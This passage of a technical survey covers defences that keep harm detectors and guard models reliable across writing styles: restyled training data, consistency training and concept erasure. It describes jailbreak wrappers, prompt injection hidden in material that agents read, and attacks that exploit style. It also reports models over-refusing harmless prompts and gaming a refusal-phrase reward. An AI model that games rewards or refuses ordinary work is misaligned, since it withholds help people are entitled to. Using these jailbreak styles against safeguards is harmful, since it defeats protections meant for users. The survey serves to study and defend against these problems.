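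SafeStyle's advantage over ordinary refusals was often smaller on real instruction data, which mixes many styles. On Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions, fine-tuning without a defence raised Llama's attack success rate by 41.6 points. With ordinary refusals added to the training data, the rate fell by 3.7 points instead, and with SafeStyle it fell by 4.5. Matching the refusals to the style of the training data matters most when a developer trains a model for one narrow kind of writing.

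SafeStyle doesn't seem to make models refuse everything in the trained style. Its win rates on harmless requests stayed close to those of the other defences, which would be unlikely if the models had started refusing many of them. But those were ordinary requests, and harmless requests that sound harmful would be a harder test.

### The same wrappers on harmful and harmless prompts

*HaloGuard 1.0* trains a whole guard model on data that puts the same wrappers, including role-play, claims of authority, encodings and unusual layouts, around both harmful and harmless prompts. If both kinds of prompt come wrapped in role-play, the detector can't treat role-play itself as a sign of harm. The dataset contains 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful, and training used nearly all of them.

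The developers drew the final dataset from a pool in which 74,419 prompts had a wrapper written by a language model and 210,396 had an automatic change, such as a new format or encoding. They applied both to 25,558 prompts so that the detector would also train on combinations. They also took tone and length from real prompts and applied them to both prompts in each pair of harmful and harmless prompts.

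The smaller version of HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best of eight other open guard models, some of them far larger. It blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. A version with 4 billion parameters reached an F1 of about 92, but the developers give two conflicting rates for how often it blocks harmless prompts, 3.5% and 4.7%.

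They also reviewed 1,420 errors and attributed about half of them to wrong labels in the benchmarks. Correcting those labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1% and its false block rate to 3.2%. However, they judged the labels against HaloGuard's own policy, which favours HaloGuard.

These results don't show how much the wrappers helped, because HaloGuard also differs from its rivals in its policy and its matched pairs. Some of the benchmarks may also favor HaloGuard, because its developers took phrasing from the training portions of WildGuard and ToxicChat, two public collections of prompts. Its largest leads, of 7 to 8 points, came on the test portions of those collections.

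A mistake during development is more direct evidence that restyled training data should include both harmful and harmless examples. The developers first translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The detector then treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Adding verse only to harmful requests creates the same problem. The developers fixed the data by translating the harmless counterparts too, and the final set covered 46 languages.

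The fix only partly worked. The smaller model blocked 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English and 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

The developers blame the false alarms on thin training data in those languages, especially a shortage of harmful examples. But that shortage should have made the detector less likely to flag prompts in Indian languages, where only 28.7% of the training prompts were harmful, compared with 45.4% in English. Translation quality or a lack of varied harmless examples seems a more likely cause. Either way, including a style in both classes isn't enough if the examples are poor.

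HaloGuard's approach comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, in which a written policy guides a language model as it generates training data. Xiao et al. say Anthropic also varied the style of that data. According to HaloGuard's developers, Anthropic used a single general pool of harmless examples instead of matched pairs. Anthropic has not released its classifiers, so outsiders can't easily compare the two approaches.

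### What happens when only malicious text changes style

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) restyles examples from only one class. Its detector looks for malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material that an AI agent reads. It scores each sentence using the sentence itself, the user's request and the surrounding text, then deletes any sentence it classifies as malicious. A false alarm can therefore remove information the agent needs.

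A language model rewrote each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles, and the researchers left the harmless text around it unchanged. They then trained the detector further with

loss = w × (loss on restyled examples) + (1 − w) × (loss on original examples)

where a larger w gives the restyled examples more influence. To test it, they had another language model rewrite each attack repeatedly, using feedback on whether the last attempt had worked. The detector never saw these attacks in training.

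The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. It counts completed tasks in runs without an attack, and it counts an attack as successful if the attack achieves its goal. The training data imitated tasks from one of the two benchmarks, AgentDojo, but the tasks in the other, AgentDyn, were new to the detector.

| Weight w | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed |
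|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Training on simple restyled examples helped the detector against stronger attacks it had never seen. But the detector also deleted more harmless text, until the agent could no longer complete any of the AgentDyn tasks. The drop at the tiny weight of 0.001 probably comes from the extra training, because the detector with a weight of 0 got no extra training.

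Restyling only malicious text would be expected to cause over-blocking, but the experiment doesn't prove that it did. Liu and colleagues also tried shifting the numbers that represent malicious sentences, without rewriting any text. At a weight of 0.1, that version completed only 6.7% of AgentDyn tasks. Neither version varied the harmless sentences, so restyling those too would be a useful next test.

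The drop in completed tasks also depended on the type of task. At a weight of 0.05, the detector stopped every attack on banking tasks, and the agent completed as many of those tasks as before. On tasks involving GitHub, a site for sharing code, the completion rate fell from 50% to 5%, while the attack success rate fell only from 8.3% to 4.3%. A developer would therefore have to choose the weight separately for each use.

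### Styles that nobody listed

The overlap measure covers only the styles in the training data, so a set perfectly balanced across prose, polite questions and verse would score 1 even if it contained no legal letters.

There is little evidence on new styles. Liu and colleagues tested unfamiliar attacks but reported results by task rather than by style. Some of the attacks may have used one of the seven training styles, so the results don't show how the detector handles a style absent from training.

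Xiao et al. found that protection carried over only partly from one style to another. When they fine-tuned Llama on poems, only adding refusals of requests for poems fully preserved its safety. When they fine-tuned it on requests for legal documents, the attack success rate, averaged over six styles, fell by 1.5 points with SafeStyle and by 0.9 points with ordinary refusals. That difference is tiny, and the average includes the legal style itself, so the result is weak evidence about new styles.

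How a developer splits the data also determines what a test can measure. HaloGuard puts each prompt and its harmless counterpart, wrapped copies and translations together in either the training data or the test data, so that the detector can't score well by recognising a prompt it has already seen in another form. But this split tests new content only in familiar styles. To test new styles, a developer has to leave a style out of training entirely, then measure both missed harm and false blocks on it.

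### Rewriters' habits and wrong labels

A detector can also learn to rely on the marks that language models leave on rewritten text instead of on harmful content. HaloGuard reports that generated prompts tended to be longer than requested and that translation turned terse or slangy requests into polished prose. If a model rewrites only the harmful examples, polish becomes a sign of harm. Rewriting both classes prevents polish from predicting the label, but the detector may still learn to handle only machine-written verse and misjudge a poem written by a person.

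To reduce these habits, HaloGuard's developers had the translator name the tone of each prompt, then keep that tone in the translation. They also had to remove failed translations. One model got stuck repeating words in over 27% of its Yoruba output, and another refused in Swahili to translate a harmful prompt, which an English-language filter failed to catch. Translators refused between 5% and 20% of harmful prompts in most languages. These refusals can leave fewer harmful examples than harmless ones, even when a developer starts with equal numbers of each.

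A rewrite can also make a label wrong. Suppose a rewriter turns 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests into verse, but softens 100 of the harmful ones so much that they become harmless. If the copies keep their original labels, 100 of the 1,100 harmless poems are labeled harmful. The detector learns to flag verse too often, even though α is still 1. This happens because α is calculated from all the labels, including the wrong ones.

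HaloGuard's developers had a language model reject translations that softened a harmful prompt. In a trial with Amharic, this check rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The developers therefore switched it off for several African languages.

Copying an example's label to its restyled version is riskiest for abuse, because the style itself can be harmful. HaloGuard avoids this by covering only requests for harmful help. Its developers left insults and hate speech for a later version, and the current one gives a plain insult a score near zero.

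## Training a model to give the same verdict on every rewrite

A restyled training example still needs a label, usually copied from the original. Consistency training does without labels and uses the model's own verdicts instead. In the version that Pinneri and Louizos built for guard models, it works like this:

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of a text.
2. The guard model scores each paraphrase.
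3. A formula combines the scores into one shared target.
4. Training adjusts the guard model so that every score moves towards the target.

This training doesn't require anyone to label text as harmful or harmless, so a developer can use as much text as the rewriter can paraphrase. The risk is that the training target can be wrong, because it comes from the scores of the model that needs correcting rather than from a label a person can check. If it is wrong, the model learns the same mistake on every paraphrase.

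Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general formula that covers most such methods:

loss = average of d( f(x, r₁), f(x, r₂) )

Here x is a text, r₁ and r₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is what should match between them (a score, a written answer or the activations), and d measures how much the two results differ. Harm doesn't appear in the formula, so a detector that labels everything safe has a loss of zero. How well a method works depends a lot on how it keeps training from reaching that solution.

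### Choosing the target

Pinneri and Louizos trained six open guard models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. The texts came from a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, which replied to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting subtle hate speech. The same model then paraphrased the replies and discarded paraphrases that it classified as changing the meaning.

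Before training, paraphrasing often flipped even the verdicts that these models had confidently given as unsafe, meaning a safety score of 0.25 or less. To reduce this, Pinneri and Louizos minimised the average distance between the scores p₁ to pₙ and the target p̂, known as the L1 loss:

loss = ( |p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂| ) / n

They compared three targets: the mean of the scores, the median, and a "skew-aware" target of their own. Suppose that five paraphrases of a reply get safety scores of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.97, where anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. The mean is 0.51 and the median is 0.30. The skew-aware target takes three steps:

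1. Convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives −1.73, −1.39, −0.85, 2.94 and 3.48.
2. Measure the skew from the quartiles, which here are the second, third and fourth values: (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁) = 3.25 / 4.33 = 0.75.
3. If the skew is positive, as here, a few scores are much higher than the rest, and the target is the 25th percentile. If it is negative, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.

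The target is therefore 0.20, and the loss is (0.05 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.75 + 0.77) / 5 = 0.33. Training lowers the two high scores. If the target were the mean, training would raise the three unsafe scores to 0.51, and all five paraphrases would pass as safe.

In the experiments, training towards the mean often gave the fewest flips, but it did so by raising safety scores. Some models no longer scored any reply as confidently unsafe. Before training, paraphrases of a reply scored as unsafe often scored as safe, while the reverse was rare. This may explain the rise, since averaging would then raise many low scores and lower few high ones.

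Accuracy also fell on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels. The table shows the average change from each model's accuracy before training.

| Target | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.7% | −1.3% |
| Median | −0.6% | −1.5% |
| Skew-aware | +2.8% | +2.4% |

The skew-aware target follows the larger cluster of scores, whether or not that cluster is right, so it isn't always cautious, although Pinneri and Louizos call it conservative. In the mirror image of the example, the scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. Their mean is 0.49, which counts as unsafe, but the skew-aware target is 0.80. If the reply is harmful and the guard model recognised this in only two of the five paraphrases, training on that target teaches the model to miss the harm in all five.

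Bad paraphrases are another source of error. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, Qwen was right only 64% of the time when it judged that two sentences meant the same thing. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but Qwen then found fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases.

One published test pair presents "They should go back to their own country" as a paraphrase of a sentence about people being required to return to their national jurisdictions. Llama Guard 3 8B scored the blunt version 0.02 and the formal one 0.50. After training, the scores were 0.06 and 0.19, so the verdicts now agree. But the blunt version is a familiar taunt and the formal one could come from a legal notice, so some of the original difference may have been justified.

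### How much the flip rate fell

With the skew-aware target, Llama Guard 3 8B's average flip rate fell from 44.53% to 24.66%, and its accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Across all six models, the average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy rose for five models and fell by 0.1 points for the sixth.

The average flip rate is a poor summary because it gives equal weight to three groups of replies (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe), however many replies each group contains. For the trained Llama Guard 3 8B, the published average also doesn't match the three published group rates, which average 27.8%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

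The average flip rate can also fall without any verdict changing. Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model less overconfident, divides every log-odds value by a constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39, which moves the reply from the confidently unsafe group to the ambiguous one but leaves it below 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos applied temperature scaling to the original Llama Guard 3 8B. Every reply kept its label, but the average flip rate fell to 20.31%, lower than after consistency training.

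They also report flip rates for replies divided only at the threshold of 0.5, which temperature scaling can't affect:

| Guard model | Replies scored unsafe, before → after | Replies scored safe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
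| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

Training made unsafe verdicts more stable in every model, but it made safe verdicts less stable in five of the six. Even a small increase in flips among safe verdicts matters if most replies score as safe. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate at which rewriting flipped the verdict fell by 9.1 points among unsafe verdicts and rose by 1.05 points among safe ones. If fewer than about 10% of replies score as unsafe, both before and after training, the trained model flips on more replies in total than the untrained one.

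### Four styles left out of training

To test whether the guard models had learned more than to tolerate ordinary paraphrases, Pinneri and Louizos had replies rewritten in four styles that were not in the training data: Shakespearean English, legalese, overly dramatic prose and pirate talk. These are the flip rates before and after training:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
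|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

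Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains carry over to unseen styles. Flips among confidently unsafe verdicts fell in all six models, although some of the rates may be based on very few cases, since one flip in five would give 20.0% and one in six would give 16.7%. But flips among confidently safe verdicts rose in both versions of Llama Guard 3 and in the larger Granite Guardian, and fell in the other three models.

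A flip from safe to unsafe can mean that the guard model blocks a harmless reply because it is written in pirate speak, or that the new wording exposes harm the model had missed. The replies had no human labels, so the flip rates don't show which happened.

The new styles also changed verdicts far more often than ordinary paraphrases did. Before training, ordinary paraphrases flipped less than 1% of confidently safe verdicts in every model, while the new styles flipped 6% to 49%. After training, the new styles still flipped 4% to 30%. Testing only ordinary paraphrases would have badly underestimated how often verdicts change in an unusual style.

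### Matching answers or matching activations

Chat models often refuse a harmful request in plain words but answer it when it is wrapped in a role-play or a long list of harmless requests. The response to the plain version is already right, so it can serve as the training target instead of an average. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training a model to give the same response to the wrapped request.

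In the simpler method, the model answers the plain request, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. This is called bias-augmented consistency training because earlier researchers developed it to stop hints in a question from biasing models.

The alternative is activation consistency training, which tries to make the model process both versions alike before it writes anything. Its loss is

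loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖ h(wrapped) − h₀(plain) ‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model, which stay fixed. The loss compares only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share, because comparing every position made training unstable.

The Google DeepMind researchers built their training pairs from a public set of harmful requests. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The table shows attack success rates on two test sets of harmful requests, and how often the models answered two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful.

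| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks | WildGuardTest attacks | XSTest, harmless answered | WildJailbreak, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
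| Gemma 3 27B, activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Training Gemini to match answers stopped far more attacks, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from 2%. These prompts use the same kinds of wrapping as the attacks. Every training pair taught the model to refuse a wrapped request, so the wrapping itself could become a reason to refuse, as non-Latin script did for HaloGuard. Irpan and colleagues expect mixing in harmless examples to solve this, but they did not test it. Other training settings gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal.

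The harmless test sets contained only 86 and 105 prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The wrappers also change more than style, since many add a fictional scene or instructions never to refuse.

A model can learn to give more similar answers to two versions of a prompt while its activations for them become less similar. This happened when the smaller Gemma 3 4B was trained to resist users' wrong suggestions, so training a model to match its answers doesn't work by making the activations match.

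Fixed answers can also teach a model the wording of its training data. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had the model write a new answer to the wrapped request at every training step. A frozen copy of the model, given only the plain request, then computed the probability it would assign to each token of that answer. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

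Training on fixed answers and training on a model's own fresh answers both stopped nearly all of a fixed set of new attacks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. This attacker succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests to two Qwen3 models trained on fixed answers, but on 0% and 1% when those models were trained on their own fresh answers. On a third model, gpt-oss-20b, both defences resisted the attacker, but the version trained on fixed answers refused many more harmless requests, and its accuracy on three tests of general ability fell below 10%.

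### When feedback is more reliable for some versions

Some versions of a request are easier to grade than others. A program can check whether a model picked the safe option in a multiple-choice question, but an open-ended reply needs an LLM judge, which can be wrong or easy to fool. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* that treating both kinds of feedback alike can make a model less safe.

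Let Rₐ be the model's error on the checkable version, which they call the anchor, and Rₒ its error on the open-ended one. An ordinary consistency penalty is proportional to

(Rₐ − Rₒ)²

Suppose the anchor's error is 0.1 and the open-ended error is 0.5, so the squared gap is 0.16. Training can remove the gap equally well by lowering the open-ended error to 0.1 or by raising the anchor's error to 0.5. Wang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a strong enough penalty on the gap makes it possible to improve the overall training score while increasing the anchor's error.

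Their remedy is to treat Rₐ as a fixed number when computing the penalty's effect on the model, so that the penalty trains the model only on the open-ended version. The penalty also discourages replies to the open-ended version that earn a higher reward than the anchor, because the model may be exploiting the judge in those cases.

Qwen2.5-14B was trained on safety, moral and mathematical questions, each in several versions. The safety questions came from a set of harmful requests, and their open-ended versions used common jailbreak templates. The table gives the safety results. The new versions came from different language models and different ways of writing prompts.

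| Penalty | All familiar versions handled safely | All new versions handled safely | Single new prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 13.7% | 73.0% |
| Ordinary | 35.4% | 8.8% | 62.3% |
| Anchored | 84.6% | 60.8% | 88.2% |

Without a penalty, the model safely handled 73.0% of single new prompts, but it safely handled every version of only 13.7% of requests. The ordinary penalty made all three results worse. The penalty did much less damage in mathematics, where a program can check most of the versions. There, the share of problems solved in every familiar version fell only from 64.6% to 60.7%. This supports the explanation that unequal feedback causes the problem.

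In a harsher test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that gave full reward to any open-ended reply containing a refusal phrase. Without the penalty, the model learned to earn the reward but did not become safe. It also earned the reward when trained with the anchored penalty, but a stricter judge then found its replies much safer.

However, Wang and colleagues report no results on harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from refusing more often overall. Their method also needs a trustworthy anchor. For a harm detector, this could be a plain-prose request with a human label, alongside unlabelled versions in verse and legalese. Training would then move the verdicts on the restyled versions towards the verdict on the plain request, but not the reverse.

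### Beyond the rewrites in the training data

Consistency training can carry over to new cases of the same kind. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied prompts that list harmless facts about a historical figure until the model starts to speak as that person. They trained Gemma 3 27B to give its normal answers despite facts about Hitler. The version trained to match answers stopped adopting any of 44 personas, 43 of which were not used in this training.

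A seemingly minor change to the prompt can still undo much of the effect of training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. All four training methods worked on the hint used in training, but less well on five other kinds of hint. Training always put the hint before the question, and when it came at the end of the prompt, the two methods that match the model's internal states removed less than a tenth of the hint's influence.

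The models also learned to ignore correct hints. Across most combinations of model and method, correct hints lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones. A model minimises a consistency loss by ignoring the hint, so the loss alone doesn't teach it when a hint is useful. Gupta and colleagues tried setting the training targets according to whether the hint was correct, but this mostly weakened the training's effect on wrong hints too. Hints aren't styles, but a detector trained to ignore sarcasm in harmless questions could also start to ignore it in harassment, where it matters.

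Consistency training can also spread a fault the model already has. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately trained models to misbehave and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two Irpan and colleagues compared. Training for consistent activations cut cheating on tasks by 55 points, and training for consistent answers cut it by 49. But in models that had learned to agree with users' wrong answers, the same methods increased this agreement by 19 and 10 points respectively. Africa and Mani explain that these models often gave bad answers even to the plain prompts, so the training target contained the fault. Irpan and colleagues had avoided this by keeping only requests that the model refused in plain form. A guard model that misses a kind of harm in plain prose needs labelled examples of it before consistency training can help.

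Even a loss of zero guarantees agreement only on the rewrites used in training. To estimate how often the label flips on other rewrites, a developer can restyle new requests with the same rewriter and test the detector on them. If none of 300 randomly chosen requests changes its label, the true flip rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That bound covers only requests from the same source, rewritten in the same way. If the rewriter never produces pirate talk, the flip rate for pirate talk could be anything. Even where the bound holds, the detector may be giving the same wrong verdict on every version of a request.

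## Erasing style from a model's activations

Concept erasure edits a model's activations before they reach the harm probe, whereas consistency training changes the detector until it ignores style. Suppose a chat model receives the painted-shut window question in verse. Its activations at any one layer reflect both the question and the verse. An eraser, often a single matrix multiplication, changes the activations so that a classifier can no longer distinguish verse from prose, and the harm probe scores the result. This adds little computation, and the chat model can still use the original activations to reply in verse.

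### Training against an adversary

Some early style transfer systems trained an encoder against an adversary to hide sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used the same method on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained the encoder to keep the information a classifier needed for its main task while hiding the race, gender or age of the tweet's author from the adversary.

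One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was whether it had mentioned another user. The race labels were really dialect labels, because software assigned them by using a tweet's words and location to decide whether it was in African American or standard American English. This part of the experiment was therefore close to a test of erasing style. Random guessing would be right half the time for every attribute.

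A new classifier trained on the finished encoder's vectors could still predict the attribute, even though the adversary's accuracy had fallen to about 50% during training. Subramanian and colleagues found the same for sentiment.

| Task and hidden attribute | Fresh classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | Fresh classifier, encoder trained with one |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
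| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some of the information, but never all of it. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties didn't reliably help. Using five adversaries at once lowered the first figure from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the encoder could no longer learn the sentiment task.

These encoders were tiny by today's standards, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. Later researchers still test erased representations with newly trained classifiers, but many have replaced the adversary with linear methods, whose effects are easier to calculate.

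### Removing one direction at a time

A linear classifier uses only an activation's position along the direction of its weights, w. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, remove such directions one by one, a method called iterative nullspace projection. Applied to style, it would work like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the style from the activations.
2. Subtract the part of each activation that lies along the classifier's weights: x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w. Now w·x′ is 0 for every text, so the classifier gives them all the same score.
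3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited activations. It can often still find the style in another direction.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest style.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this to remove gender associations from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling "male" words from "female" ones fell from 100% to 49.3%.

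Each round deletes a dimension that may also hold useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one projection based on the difference between the groups' averages blocked linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds, and changed the similarities between other words less.

### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear erasure is complete, meaning no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, if and only if every group has the same average activation.

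One half of the proof is simple. A linear classifier's average score for verse equals its score for the average verse activation, and the same holds for prose. Because the usual loss functions are convex, the classifier's average loss can't be lower than it would be if every text had the average activation for its style. If the two averages are the same, every text would then get the same score, so a constant guess does just as well.

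Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with style, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With only two styles, the formula simplifies to

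r(x) = x − k(x) δ, where k(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

and δ is the average verse activation minus the average prose activation. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. LEACE estimates how far each text lies towards verse and subtracts that much of δ.

LEACE removes far less than iterative nullspace projection. To erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 and still left some of the information.

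Belrose and colleagues also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The classifier recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, and erasure reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. If a developer erased style and then trained a harm classifier on the result, the gap in detection rates between styles might rebound in the same way.

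### What happens when style and harm are correlated

An invented example shows how erasing style can damage harm detection. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first, x₁, averages 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The second, x₂, averages 1 for verse and −1 for prose. Half of the requests are harmful, and verse makes up 80% of the harmful requests but 20% of the harmless ones.

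1. Since 80% of the verse is harmful, x₁ averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in verse. The average verse activation is (0.6, 1), and the average prose activation is (−0.6, −1).
2. The difference is δ = (1.2, 2). Although only x₂ measures style, δ points partly towards harm.
3. LEACE removes all variation along δ. This leaves one usable number, u = x₁ − 0.6x₂, which stays the same when an activation moves along δ, because 1.2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.

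| Requests | Share of all requests | Average harm score before, x₁ | Average harm score after, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful verse | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Harmful prose | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Harmless verse | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Harmless prose | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

The erasure works, because u averages 0 in both verse and prose. But it also shrinks the gap between the average harmful request and the average harmless one from 2 to 1.28. This 36% loss is the square of the 0.6 correlation between style and harm.

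The effect on errors is larger. Suppose x₁ and x₂ also vary randomly around their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A detector that flags requests with x₁ above 0 is wrong 2.3% of the time. The best linear detector after erasure flags requests with u above 0 and is wrong about 20% of the time. It misses 25% of harmful verse and 0.3% of harmful prose.

Unlike the original score x₁, u depends on style. Rewriting a harmful prose request as verse now lowers its score from 1.6 to 0.4 on average, so erasing style has given attackers a reason to write in verse. If the developer had fitted the eraser on data with every request in both styles, δ would have been (0, 2), and LEACE would have removed only x₂.

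### Erasing style within each class

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this problem doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. For harm detection, suppose style and harm are correlated and an eraser has made the average activation the same in every style. Any linear score that still separates harmful from harmless requests on average must then score the styles differently, on average, within at least one of those classes.

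They demonstrated the effect on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs with a tube went from being easier to detect than those without one to being harder, much like the harmful verse in the example.

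Their remedy, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the differences that remain within each class. In the example, verse and prose differ by (0, 2) in both the harmful and harmless classes, so the method would delete x₂ and leave x₁ alone. On the X-rays, it raised the AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs to 0.865. Among images with the same diagnosis, it hid the tube about as well as LEACE did.

Verse would still get a higher average harm score than prose under this method, as it should when more of the verse is harmful. But the developer needs texts labelled for both style and harm, including enough of the rare combinations. The method also helps only when style and harm are strongly correlated. He and colleagues tried it on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and it had no advantage over LEACE for the weakly correlated pairs.

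### What non-linear classifiers can still find

Two styles can have the same average activation and still be distinguishable. Suppose an activation is always 0 for prose, but is 1 or −1 with equal probability for verse. Both styles average 0, and a linear classifier learns nothing about style from the activation, but its square is always 0 for prose and 1 for verse.

Real representations also keep such traces. After the 35 rounds of nullspace projection, a small neural network still recovered the gender associations of words with 85.0% accuracy. On the photographs of faces, He and colleagues found that after LEACE, linear classifiers barely detected the erased attribute in new images, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

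Non-linear classifiers can recover useful information too. On the X-rays, a small neural network's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell only from 0.918 to 0.897 after LEACE, a much smaller loss than the linear classifier's. A developer could therefore limit the damage from erasure by using a non-linear harm classifier, but that classifier might also recover the style.

Guard models and chat models are non-linear, so later layers can still use what remains of style after it is erased at one layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE at every layer, in order, refitting it each time because an edit to one layer changes the next. They used this to erase information about parts of speech from seven language models. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions instead left it at 0.69. Language models rely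 heavily on grammar, so erasing verse might raise the loss less, but a chat model treated this way could lose its ability to answer in verse.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide an attribute from every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated.

### When perfect erasure costs useful information

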